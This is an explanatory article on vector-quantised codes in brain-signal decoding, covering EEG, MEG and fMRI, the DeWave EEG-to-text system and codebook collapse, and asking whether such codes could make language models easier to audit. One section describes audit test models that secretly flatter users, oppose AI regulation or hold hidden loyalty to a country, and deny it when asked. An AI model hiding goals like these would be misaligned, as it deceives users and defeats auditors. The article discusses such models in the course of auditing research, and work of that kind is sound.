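# Vector-quantised codes in brain-signal decoding, and whether they could make AI models easier to audit

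## Brain recordings, model activations and what an auditor needs

Vector quantisation replaces continuous data with entries from a finite, learned list. Researchers use it on brain recordings, often to help decode what a person was reading, hearing or trying to say. A smaller group has applied it to language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, hoping to make the models' inner workings easier to inspect.

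Brain-signal researchers and AI auditors both have to interpret long lists of unlabelled, continuous numbers. For the researchers, the list is a brain recording, and for the auditors it is a neural network's internal state partway through a calculation. Nothing marks which part of a recording was made while the person read the word "river", or which of a network's numbers bear on whether its next sentence will be honest. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a tool for turning the internal numbers of the company's AI models into text, also likens those numbers to neural activity because both are hard to understand. The comparison is limited because a researcher can copy and alter every number inside a network but can do neither with a brain.

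### What the recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Shukla, Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI*, describe headsets with 12 to 256 electrodes and voltages of roughly 2 to 500 millionths of a volt. A computer stores these voltages as a grid, with one row per electrode and one column per moment. Altaheri, Karray and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning*, estimate that only about 5% of the signal gets through the skull and other tissue. Scalp electrodes cannot register a single neuron, because only activity that tens of thousands of neurons produce in synchrony rises above the noise, according to the thesis *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025).

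Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce. The skull and scalp hardly distort those fields, so MEG generally locates activity better than EEG does. But Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) note in *Linguistics and human brain* that MEG largely misses currents that point straight out of the head and activity deep in the brain.

In electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons lay electrodes on the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They can also insert thin electrodes into the tissue. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2025) reports that the signal-to-noise ratio is ten to a hundred times better than with scalp EEG. But doctors choose the sites to find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures, so coverage varies between patients and may miss the regions a researcher wants to study.

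Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. Blood oxygen rises where active neurons draw in fresh blood, and the signal peaks about 6 to 8 seconds after the neurons fire. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a listening experiment in which the scanner took an image every two seconds, in cubes 2.6 millimetres across. At ordinary speaking speed, a listener hears several words between images.

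Zhang and colleagues compare the resolution of the four methods roughly as follows.

| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under a centimetre | Milliseconds |
| ECoG | Voltage on the cortex, after surgery | Millimetres | Under a millisecond |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | Millimetres | Seconds |

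All four pick up things other than the brain activity of interest. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, notes that EEG and MEG are sensitive to disturbances from the body and the surroundings. Eye movements and muscle tension are common sources. Heartbeat and breathing disturb fMRI. With implanted electrodes, vibrations caused by sound can leave a trace of the speech in the recording, so that a program seems to decode words from neurons when it is partly picking up audio. Yang and colleagues looked at 22 reports and found that ten described a check for this contamination.

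Brain signals also differ from person to person. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, trace the differences to anatomy, skull thickness, baseline rhythms and the mental strategy a person brings to a task. In one experiment they cite, the differences were large enough for a standard neural network to identify which of 40 people an EEG recording came from up to 62.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. This can inflate reported scores. In a test for a disease, each person is either ill or healthy throughout, so a program that has already met a person's recordings in training can get the answer right by recognising the person. Li and colleagues describe accuracies that fell from above 95% to around 60% once the test used new people. One person's signals also change between sessions and within them, which is a further obstacle to a system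 that works for everybody, according to *Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025).

### What decoding means

Decoding means predicting, from neural activity, what a person perceived or how they responded, a definition close to the one in *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (2026). Experimenters usually record people's brain activity during a task with a known answer, such as reading sentences off a screen. They pair each stretch of signal with the corresponding words, train a model on the pairs, and test it on recordings not used in training. d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, with EEG and MEG from 723 people who together read or heard five million words.

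Yang and colleagues sort language tasks by whether the person is speaking or mouthing words, speaking silently in the mind, or listening or reading. Attempted speech by people with paralysis is a separate case and has the clearest medical use. Researchers also try to recover the image a person saw or the movement they imagined making.

"Decoding" can mean picking the right item from a short list of candidates, transcribing the exact words, or recovering only the gist. These results differ greatly in strength, but all of them can be displayed as text, and Yang and colleagues insist that each needs its own test.

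### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. A layer's activation is the list it computes for a given input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each position in the text then has a running total, which is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward part, often called an MLP, works on one position at a time. Both take their input from the residual stream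 and add their output back into it. The stream passes information between layers but does no computing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the latest position into a probability for every token that could come next.

The internal vectors of the seven open models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) range in length from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers, a residual stream of 2,880 numbers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss-120b. Recording that model's residual stream after every layer gives 103,680 numbers per token. One second of EEG from 128 electrodes, at 1,024 readings a second, gives 131,072.

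The size of the activations is probably a smaller problem for an auditor than the way they encode information. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the weights around it to match, would leave the model's behaviour identical. The 417th number in the list therefore need not mean anything by itself, because what the model represents can lie in any combination of numbers. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) add in *Codebook Features* that many pieces of information share the same vector and that, because its values are continuous, nothing in it is ever fully off. An auditor cannot safely ignore even a small value, since a later layer may be using it.

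### Bottlenecks and finite vocabularies

A bottleneck is a point in a model through which all information must pass in restricted form. It may restrict width, as when a layer of 100 numbers sits between two layers of 1,000. Elhage and colleagues regard the residual stream as this kind of bottleneck because, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A vector quantiser instead restricts the values a vector can take. It replaces the vector with the closest entry in a learned list, called the codebook, and the rest of the model receives only that entry, called a code.

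A transformer's inputs and outputs are tokens from a finite vocabulary, but everything between them is continuous. Altaheri and colleagues contrast text, which has a finite vocabulary, with brain signals, which vary continuously in many dimensions at once. Once a recording has been converted into a sequence of codes, researchers can apply methods built for sentences, such as hiding a word and training a model to guess it, with little change. This accounts for much of the appeal of codes in brain-signal decoding. For transformers, Tamkin and colleagues had ordinary software in mind, where a variable holds a definite value and a programmer can follow the program from one state to the next.

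Codes also allow simple operations that are difficult with continuous vectors. An inspector can count how often each code occurs over a million conversations, log the codes behind every answer, search the log for every appearance of code 417, and compare the logs of two versions of a model line by line. The log would also be small, because a code from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits to store, while a vector of 2,880 16-bit numbers takes 46,080. However, some of the discarded bits may have carried important information. The codes also come without labels, as the vectors did, so someone still has to find out what code 417 stands for.

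### Five requirements for an auditable state

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Its test models each have one such behaviour and do not disclose it when asked: one flatters its users, another opposes AI regulation, and another is secretly loyal to a particular country. An auditor can look for such behaviours with black-box tools, which use the model's input and output text, or with white-box tools, which inspect or alter its activations. A record of codes would be a white-box tool. It would have to meet five requirements for auditors to have good reason to trust it and developers to have good reason to build it in.

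The record should be *readable*, with each unit having a meaning people can check. If its key lists code 417 as flattery, an auditor should be able to pull up the passages where that code appears and find flattery in them. A label can look right at a glance but still be wrong because it leaves something out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses a failure called concept leakage, in which a variable affects the output just as the analysis predicts but carries information missing from its description.

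It should be *complete*, so that the record misses little of importance. If a model's loyalty to one country is encoded in the part of the vector that the codes discard, and that part still reaches later layers by another route, the log will show no sign of the loyalty even though it still slants the answers. No method can be expected to be literally complete, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets a more practical standard, requiring that the named variables account for a stated share of the model's prediction and that the unexplained remainder be reported. Completeness also conflicts with readability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, contrasts a tiny hand-labelled diagram of a mechanism, which is readable but incomplete, with a massive automatically extracted one, which may match the computation but which nobody can read.

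The units should be *causal*, meaning that changing one changes the model's behaviour as its label predicts. Replacing the flattery code with a neutral one should stop the model from flattering the user without affecting its arithmetic. Collecting the passages where a code appears cannot establish this, because a code might accompany flattery without contributing to it. Tamkin and colleagues treat such associations as hypotheses and use interventions, deliberate changes to the model's internal state, as evidence of cause.

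A code's meaning should be *stable* across inputs and across retraining. A code that marks flattery in one prompt should mark it in a paraphrase, and a counterpart should appear when developers retrain the codebook from a different random start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside networks), describes a way to measure stability across retraining, which is to run the method with several random seeds, score how similar the resulting sets of features are for each pair of runs, and average the scores. In related work on single neurons, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) examines whether a neuron's explanation stays the same when the researcher probes the network with a different dataset. Without stability, an auditor would have to work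 out what the codes mean again for every new version of the model, and could not compare old logs with new ones.

Finally, the record should leave the model nearly as capable as it was. A company is unlikely to release a model with a perfectly legible internal state if it writes worse code than the model it replaces. This requirement is harder to meet for codebooks than for most interpretability tools, which only observe a finished model, because a codebook is a bottleneck inside the model and changes what every later layer receives.

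## How a vector quantiser turns continuous data into codes

Engineers first used vector quantisation in signal processing, to compress data such as speech. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1984 article by Robert Gray, who had already published an algorithm for designing quantisers with Yoseph Linde and Andres Buzo in 1980. The version most common in neural networks comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), which puts a quantiser in the middle of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The result is called a VQ-VAE (vector quantised variational autoencoder). DeWave, which translates EEG into text, and LaBraM, a general-purpose EEG model, both contain quantisers of this kind.

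### Encoder, lookup, replacement and decoder

An encoder, usually a neural network, turns the input into a vector z. The quantiser holds K codes of the same length as z, written c_1 to c_K, and finds the one nearest to z:

k = argmin_j ‖z − c_j‖

The double bars stand for distance, and argmin_j means the value of j that makes the distance smallest. The quantiser then replaces z with c_k. A second network, the decoder, uses c_k to reconstruct the input or perform some other task. A log only has to store the index k, since anyone with the codebook can look up the vector. An image or a recording usually produces many vectors, one for each patch or stretch of time, and the quantiser uses the same codebook for all of them.

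If a codebook contains four codes, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the encoder produces (0.8, 0.3), the squared distances to the codes are 0.13, 1.13, 3.33 and 2.33. The nearest code is (1, 0), so the decoder receives that, and the squared quantisation error is 0.13. Identifying one code out of four takes 2 bits. The vectors (0.9, −0.2) and (5, 4) are also nearest to (1, 0), so they are indistinguishable from (0.8, 0.3) after the lookup.

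Some quantisers select by cosine similarity instead of distance. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Here (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.94 with (1, 0) and 0.35 with (0, 1), so the quantiser again chooses the first code. The two rules always agree when every code has the same length, as these four do. When lengths vary, they can disagree. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) observed in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models* that if the codes are much longer than the encoder's outputs, selecting by distance assigns nearly all the outputs to the shortest code, whatever their direction. Scaling all vectors to length 1 before the lookup avoids this, but discards any information that the length of z carried.

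### Training through a step that has no gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) and adjusts the weight accordingly. The lookup makes this calculation useless for training the encoder. Moving z from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.3) leaves the output at exactly (1, 0), so the gradient is zero. At the boundary between two codes, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist.

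Van den Oord and colleagues got round this with an older technique, the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass, the quantiser replaces z with c_k. On the backward pass, the algorithm copies the decoder's gradient at c_k to z unchanged. Programmers write the quantiser's output as z + sg[c_k − z], where sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. If a smaller first coordinate in the decoder's input would reduce the loss, training adjusts the encoder to lower the first coordinate of z. After enough adjustments, z crosses a boundary and the lookup returns a different code.

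The copied gradient is only approximately right, because it was computed at c_k, whereas the encoder produced z. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the estimate as biased but effective. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* that the error is at most the distance between z and c_k multiplied by a measure of how sharply the loss curves near c_k. A codebook that fits the data poorly therefore misdirects the encoder's training as well as losing information.

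*Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives. One is the "rotation trick", which rotates and rescales the gradient according to the angle between z and c_k and their relative lengths. Another is the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the hard choice during training with a random, softened one that has a gradient.

The straight-through copy skips over the codes themselves, so the decoder's task gives them no reason to move. For this reason the VQ-VAE loss has three parts:

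L = L_task + ‖sg[z] − c_k‖² + β‖z − sg[c_k]‖²

The task loss measures how well the decoder does its job. In an autoencoder, that job is reconstructing the input, but Łańcucki and colleagues note that it can also be a supervised task, such as recognising speech. Without the task loss, the encoder could map every input to the same vector. A single code would then match that vector perfectly but carry no information about the input.

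The middle term is the codebook loss, which moves the selected code towards z. Without it the codes would stay at their initial values. The last term, the commitment loss, moves z towards the selected code. Nothing else fixes the scale of the encoder's outputs, so without it they could keep growing and the codes might never get close to them. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight β to 0.25 and found that results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

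Many systems replace the codebook loss with moving averages. A code's squared error is lowest when the code sits at the mean of all the vectors assigned to it, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, uses the same rule. Training handles only a small batch of data at a time, so the algorithm keeps a running count and a running sum of the vectors assigned to each code. At each batch it multiplies the old count and sum by a number γ, often 0.99, and adds the batch's count and sum multiplied by 1 − γ. The code's new position is the running sum divided by the running count.

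Łańcucki and colleagues proved that, if the count stays at one, this procedure is equivalent to training on the codebook loss with a different learning rate. In the example, one step on the codebook loss with a learning rate of 0.1 moves (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06). The moving average with γ at 0.8 gives the same result: 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0.8, 0.3) = (0.96, 0.06). Letting the counts vary adjusts the learning rate separately for each code.

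If the codes end up as cluster centres anyway, one could instead train an ordinary autoencoder, freeze it and run k-means on its vectors, which would take less computation. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, ask why the codes should be trained together with the encoder, and know of no study that answers this. They guess that a quantiser present during training stops the autoencoder from simply learning to copy its input.

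### How much a code can carry

One code from a codebook of K codes carries at most log₂ K bits, no matter how long the vector it replaces is. With 1,024 codes, that limit is 10 bits. A sequence of T codes carries at most T log₂ K bits.

Van den Oord and colleagues compressed colour images of 128 by 128 pixels into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each chosen from a codebook of 512. Each code took 9 bits, so the image shrank about 42-fold, and the reconstructions were only slightly blurrier than the originals. In a more extreme test, they compressed a frame from a simulated 3D environment into three codes, or 27 bits, which is less than computers normally use to store one decimal number. The reconstruction kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls, but the decoder generated fine texture that the codes had not stored.

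Making a single codebook more precise quickly increases the computation needed, because each additional bit doubles the number of codes. *Neural Speech Coding for Real-time Communications using Constant Bitrate Scalar Quantization* (Brendel, Pia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of speech coded at 1,500 bits per second in 20-millisecond frames. Each frame gets 30 bits, so a single codebook would need 2³⁰ codes, about a billion, and the quantiser would have to compare every frame with all of them.

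Residual vector quantisation solves this by working in stages. The first stage picks the nearest code, each later stage codes the error left by the one before, and the decoder receives the sum of the chosen codes. In the running example, the first stage leaves a remainder of (0.8, 0.3) − (1, 0) = (−0.2, 0.3). If the second stage uses the same four codes scaled by 0.3, the nearest to the remainder is (0, 0.3), which brings the total to (1, 0.3) and cuts the squared error from 0.13 to 0.04. The two choices take 4 bits in total.

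M stages of K codes each provide M log₂ K bits. Three stages of 1,024 codes would supply the 30 bits for a frame of speech with only 3,072 stored codes. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *iEEG Can Help EEG*, use a residual quantiser for brain signals. They train it on recordings from electrodes inside the skull and pass scalp EEG through it, hoping to remove whatever does not resemble the cleaner signal.

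Residual stages make the codes harder to read. In the example, the second-stage code (0, 0.3) means "slightly above the first code's point", so it stands for a different point depending on the first code. Mistakes also accumulate, since each stage works with what the previous one left.

Product quantisation, also called grouped quantisation, cuts the vector into M pieces and gives each piece its own codebook. It offers the same M log₂ K bits, but its codebook entries are shorter, so it stores fewer numbers and each lookup takes less computation. Quantising each coordinate of the example separately to 0.5 or −0.5 turns (0.8, 0.3) into (0.5, 0.5). This takes 2 bits and happens to give the same squared error as before, 0.13.

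Splitting can increase error because it ignores relationships between the pieces. If all the data lie along a diagonal line, sixteen codes placed freely can spread out along it, whereas only four cells of a four-by-four grid touch it. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, prove more generally that with the same number of possible outputs, the best unrestricted codebook never has a larger error than the best product codebook, and its advantage can be large when the data occupy few dimensions.

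A third way to represent more with a codebook is top-k quantisation, which selects several codes from the same codebook and adds them together. Tamkin and colleagues use it in codebook features. Choosing k codes out of C gives log₂ (C choose k) bits, where "C choose k" is the number of possible sets of k codes. Eight codes out of 1,024 carry about 65 bits. Eight residual stages of the same size would carry 80 bits, because each stage has its own codebook and it matters which code came from which stage. However, the top-k version stores one codebook instead of eight, and each code contributes the same vector whenever it appears. It can also record several things about one input, as a set of tags does.

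However, the codes must be trained to work as a sum. In the example, adding the two codes most similar to the input gives (1, 1), which has a squared error of 0.53, about four times the error from using the first code alone.

| Variant | What replaces the vector | Maximum bits | Numbers stored, for vectors of length d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single code | The nearest of K codes | log₂ K | K × d |
| Residual | The sum of M codes, one per stage | M log₂ K | M × K × d |
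| Product | M short codes joined end to end | M log₂ K | K × d |
| Top-k | The sum of k codes from a codebook of C | log₂ (C choose k) | C × d |

Li, Fu and colleagues report an image-search test in which three methods compressed each vector to 64 bits. The true nearest match came first in 22.4% of searches with product quantisation, 25.9% with residual quantisation and 29.8% with additive quantisation. Additive quantisation resembles top-k but draws each code from a different codebook, and finding the best combination took more computation. Codes that span the whole vector seem to preserve more than codes for separate pieces.

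### Codebook collapse

These budgets are maximums, and in practice a quantiser may use only a small part of its codebook. This failure, called codebook collapse, happens because training moves only the codes that are selected. A code that starts far from the data may never be selected and so never move closer.

Lu and colleagues argue that good initial codes do not prevent collapse, because the encoder keeps changing. Suppose two inputs each begin with a suitable code. Training on the first input updates its code and the encoder's weights. The new weights shift the vector for the second input, perhaps far enough that another code is now nearest. The second input's old code has not moved, and it may never be the nearest to any vector again. If this is right, larger batches should help, because more codes move at each step. Lu and colleagues did find that reconstructions improved with larger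 batches.

The simplest measure of collapse is the usage rate, the share of codes that the quantiser selects at least once. It can mislead because a code selected once in a million times still counts as used. Researchers also report perplexity, which is roughly the number of codes in effective use. If p_k is the share of selections that go to code k, perplexity is exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k). Four codes used equally have a perplexity of 4. If one of them takes 97% of the selections and the others take 1% each, the usage rate is still 100%, but the perplexity is only 1.18. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the average number of bits a code carries, which is 2 in the first case and about a quarter of a bit in the second.

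Fang, Guo and colleagues trained standard VQ-VAEs on photographs of faces. With 16,384 codes, the quantiser used 3.8% of them, and with 100,000 it used 0.6%. Both come to roughly 600 codes, so adding about 84,000 codes did not increase the number used.

Collapse can also hurt performance on the task. Łańcucki and colleagues put a quantiser inside a speech recogniser and measured how many phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) it got wrong. With ordinary training, perplexity was 16 and the error rate was 16.9%. They then rescaled the encoder's outputs, raised the codebook's learning rate and repeatedly rebuilt the codebook by clustering recent vectors. Perplexity rose to 574, and the error rate fell to 9.8%. The same recogniser without a quantiser had an error rate of 11.6%, but they had deliberately left out the usual protections against overfitting, so the quantiser probably helped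 by reducing overfitting.

A common remedy is to reset unused codes. Bao and colleagues replace any code whose running count gets too low with a vector from the current batch. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that resets reduced reconstruction error and raised perplexity, and that shortening the codes from 64 numbers to 16 helped further. Mentzer and colleagues tested a related method, which splits a heavily used code in two to replace an unused one. Without it, the share of codes in use fell from 99% to 0.78% in a model that estimates depth from photographs.

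Other remedies move the unselected codes as well. An earlier method, SimVQ, passes the whole codebook through a learned linear transformation, so every update shifts every code. Lu and colleagues propose two more methods. One moves unselected codes along with the selected one, with the nearest codes moving most, and the other replaces SimVQ's linear transformation with a small transformer. On pictures of celebrities, with a large codebook and codes of 64 numbers, a standard method used almost none of its codes, while SimVQ and both new methods used all of them. The new methods reconstructed the pictures only slightly better than SimVQ did.

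Fang, Guo and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that makes the codebook's average and spread match those of the encoder's outputs. In their face experiment, this brought usage to 100% at every codebook size, and reconstruction kept improving as the codebook grew.

Finite scalar quantisation has no learned codebook. The encoder produces a short vector, typically of fewer than ten numbers, and the quantiser scales each number into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels. With three levels, −1, 0 and 1, the example vector (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1, 0). Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 combinations, about the same as a codebook of 1,024. The codes are fixed, so training needs no codebook or commitment loss. Mentzer and colleagues found that this method used nearly all its combinations and came within 0.5% to 3% of vector quantisation on several image tasks. It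 did better than vector quantisation when codebooks were large, and they concluded that learned codebooks offered little benefit for the difficulty of training them.

Newer work has weakened that conclusion. Fang, Mou and colleagues took one trained image model, froze its encoder and swapped in thirteen quantisers, each with 65,536 possible codes. The best learned codebook had an error of 0.201, compared with 0.209 for the best product quantiser, 0.231 for the best method that rounds each number separately, and 0.272 for finite scalar quantisation. The two methods that shared the lowest error come from the same research group. Freezing an encoder built for a different quantiser may also put finite scalar quantisation at a disadvantage, because that method normally shapes the encoder during training. Still, collapse no longer seems a good reason to give up learned codebooks.

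The same experiment suggests that full usage should not be the goal. Finite scalar quantisation used every code, while an ordinary moving-average codebook used only 65.5% but had the lower error, 0.217. Across the thirteen quantisers, image quality correlated almost perfectly with quantisation error but only loosely with usage. Fang, Mou and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible error must use all its codes, but that using all its codes does not guarantee a good fit to the data.

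### What the loss leaves out

The three-part loss favours vectors that compress well and codes that the decoder can use, but none of its terms measures whether people can understand the codes. One code could cover both a brain rhythm and an unrelated eye movement without raising the loss, provided the decoder could tell from the neighbouring codes which was present. Van den Oord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a code's meaning may depend on the codes before it.

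Understandable codes sometimes appear anyway. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on raw speech, without giving it any information about phonemes. They then matched each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied. This mapping identified the correct phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. Phonemes summarise speech efficiently, so training a system to compress speech may favour codes that correspond to them. For images, however, a small study by Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that any particular code stood for a fixed visual concept, with either a learned codebook or finite scalar quantisation.

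The loss also doesn't measure whether the codes keep the information someone may later want. In *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations*, Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss (2025) ran animal calls through an already trained speech model and trained a quantiser with 50 codes on the resulting vectors. A classifier using the original vectors could tell which of 80 dogs was barking 59% of the time, while a different kind of classifier using the codes was right 17% of the time. The change of classifier accounts for an unknown part of the drop. But the codes preserved the kind of call much better than the identity of the caller, and they suspect that identity depends on subtler details that a single small codebook loses.

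Rare patterns are especially likely to be left without a code. The codebook loss is an average over the training data, so a very rare pattern adds very little to it unless its vectors lie very far from all the others. According to a theorem cited by Fang, Guo and colleagues, an ideal, very large codebook for vectors with many dimensions would spread its codes in nearly the same proportions as the data. A region that holds one in a million of the training vectors would get about one in a million of the codes, so a codebook of 1,024 would probably have none for it.

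## Translating EEG into text through a codebook

DeWave uses a vector quantiser to convert EEG from a person reading a sentence into a sequence of codes, then passes the codes to a language model to reconstruct the sentence. Duan, Zhou and colleagues, in *DeWave* (2023), describe it as the first use of discrete codes for EEG. It scored slightly better than earlier systems. However, in later experiments on a closely related system, a decoder could score about as well when random numbers replaced the EEG.

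### From a reader's EEG to a sentence

The recordings come from ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus. Thirty people read movie reviews and Wikipedia sentences while researchers recorded their EEG and tracked their eyes. The equipment took 500 readings a second from 128 channels, of which 105 remained after cleaning. Duan and colleagues used 10,874 items for training, 1,387 for development and 1,387 for the final test. These items must be recordings, with many people reading the same sentences, although Duan and colleagues call them unique sentences. Zhou and Liu (2026), in *EEGHyena2*, count only 984 different sentences in three of ZuCo's reading tasks.

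DeWave accepts EEG as either word-level features or raw waves. To produce word-level features, a program uses eye-tracking data to cut the EEG into pieces that match when the reader looked at each word. It then summarises each piece as 840 numbers, eight per channel, which measure the strength of brain rhythms in different frequency ranges. Raw waves don't require an eye tracker. A neural network takes up to 11 seconds of EEG and turns each 200-millisecond window into a vector, with a new window starting every 100 milliseconds.

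In both cases, a transformer encoder processes the vectors, and the quantiser replaces each one with the nearest of 2,048 codes, each a vector of 512 numbers. BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, then generates the sentence from the codes. The training loss has the three parts described in the previous section, with a task loss that rewards BART for assigning a high probability to the correct words.

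DeWave is trained in stages, and with raw waves it first learns to reconstruct the EEG from the codes. Duan and colleagues also tried adding a contrastive loss, which pulls matching vectors together and pushes the others apart. Here it pulls each code towards the word2vec vector (a standard numerical representation of a word's meaning) for the word at the same position in the sentence, so the tenth code is paired with the tenth word. But DeWave produces ten codes a second, while Duan and colleagues estimate that people read between about three and seven words a second, so the pairing only makes sense if the encoder learns to rearrange its input.

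Next, they train the encoder and codebook while leaving BART's weights unchanged. Finally, they train everything together, including BART. During this last stage, BART could learn what ZuCo's sentences are usually like, regardless of what the codes contain.

### What the codes could carry

Each of DeWave's codes is one of 2,048, so it can carry at most 11 bits. With word-level features, DeWave gets one code for each word the reader looked at. The recordings in Zhou and Liu's test set average 14 such words, so the codes for an average sentence would carry at most 154 bits. Choosing among the 23,890 words in Zhou and Liu's lexicon takes about 14.5 bits, so a single code can't distinguish them all. The language model would have to infer the rest from context.

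Codes for raw waves can carry more information. Ten codes a second provide at most 110 bits a second, or about 1,200 for a full 11-second recording. At the reading speeds that Duan and colleagues give, this is between 16 and 41 bits per word, enough to identify each word if the codes used that capacity to represent words. But they could also record eye movements, muscle tension or the reader's identity.

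DeWave's encoder is a transformer, so it can mix information from the whole recording into every vector before the lookup. Someone reading a log of the codes therefore also could not assume that the code at 1.2 seconds describes the brain at 1.2 seconds.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons for using codes. One is that EEG varies between people, and a nearest-neighbour lookup should remove some of this variation by mapping slightly different vectors to the same code. This works if the differences between people are small compared with the distances between codes, but Zhou and Liu's measurements suggest that this isn't true of the word-level features. A simple classifier given a single word's 840 numbers identified which of 30 people was reading with 90.5% accuracy, but distinguished content words (such as nouns and verbs) from function words (such as "the" and "of") with only 51.8% accuracy,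 where guessing gives 50%. A codebook fitted to vectors like these could easily end up with codes that represent readers instead of words, although DeWave's task loss discourages this.

The other reason concerns word order. Readers skip words and look back, so they may not look at words in the order of the sentence. Duan and colleagues argue that this mismatch affects codes less than continuous vectors because codes contain less information about timing. A code is the same wherever it occurs, but DeWave still passes the codes to BART in sequence, and none of the experiments isolates this effect.

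### Scores and a missing comparison

The main score is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. BLEU-1 is the percentage of generated words that also appear in the correct text, with a penalty for output that is too short. If the correct text is "the film is a great story told well" and a system writes "the book is a sad story told badly", five of its eight words match, so its BLEU-1 is 62.5. Common words such as "the" and "is" count as much as the words that carry the meaning. BLEU-2 to BLEU-4 count matching runs of two to four words.

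Duan and colleagues compared DeWave with several systems. The most similar was EEG-to-Text, which Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji published in 2022. It also feeds word-level features through a transformer encoder into BART, but it has no quantiser.

| Input | System | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level features | EEG-to-Text | 40.12 |
| Word-level features | DeWave | 41.35 |
| Raw waves | EEG-to-Text, adapted | 13.07 |
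| Raw waves | Wave2Vec, adapted from speech recognition | 18.15 |
| Raw waves | BENDR, adapted from EEG classification | 18.48 |
| Raw waves | DeWave | 20.51 |
| Raw waves | DeWave with the contrastive loss | 21.09 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The abstract also gives 41.35 for word-level features, but the introduction gives 42.8. The higher figure matches a result in the *Supplementary Material for DeWave*, where a version that used the larger language model Llama instead of BART scored 42.84.

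DeWave beats EEG-to-Text by 1.23 points on word-level features, but the two systems differ in their training procedure as well as in the quantiser. On raw waves, DeWave beats the best baseline by about two points. Without the training stage in which it learns to reconstruct EEG, however, its score falls from 20.51 to 16.58, below both Wave2Vec and BENDR. The advantage may therefore come more from that training than from the codes. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a direct test, which would be to remove the quantiser, leave everything else unchanged and retrain.

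Duan and colleagues tried codebooks of 1,024 to 8,192 codes and found no strong relationship between size and performance. On raw waves, 2,048 codes did best and larger codebooks did worse, which they attribute to a shortage of training data. Changing the length of the code vectors made little difference. These weak effects would be expected if the codes mattered little to the output, but codebook collapse could also explain them. Duan and colleagues do not report how many codes were in use.

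### Teacher forcing

A language model normally predicts each token from the ones it has already generated. Under teacher forcing, it receives the correct previous tokens at every step, even if its own guesses were wrong. Developers often train text generators this way because it speeds up learning. DeWave's scores, like those of EEG-to-Text before it, come from tests that also used teacher forcing.

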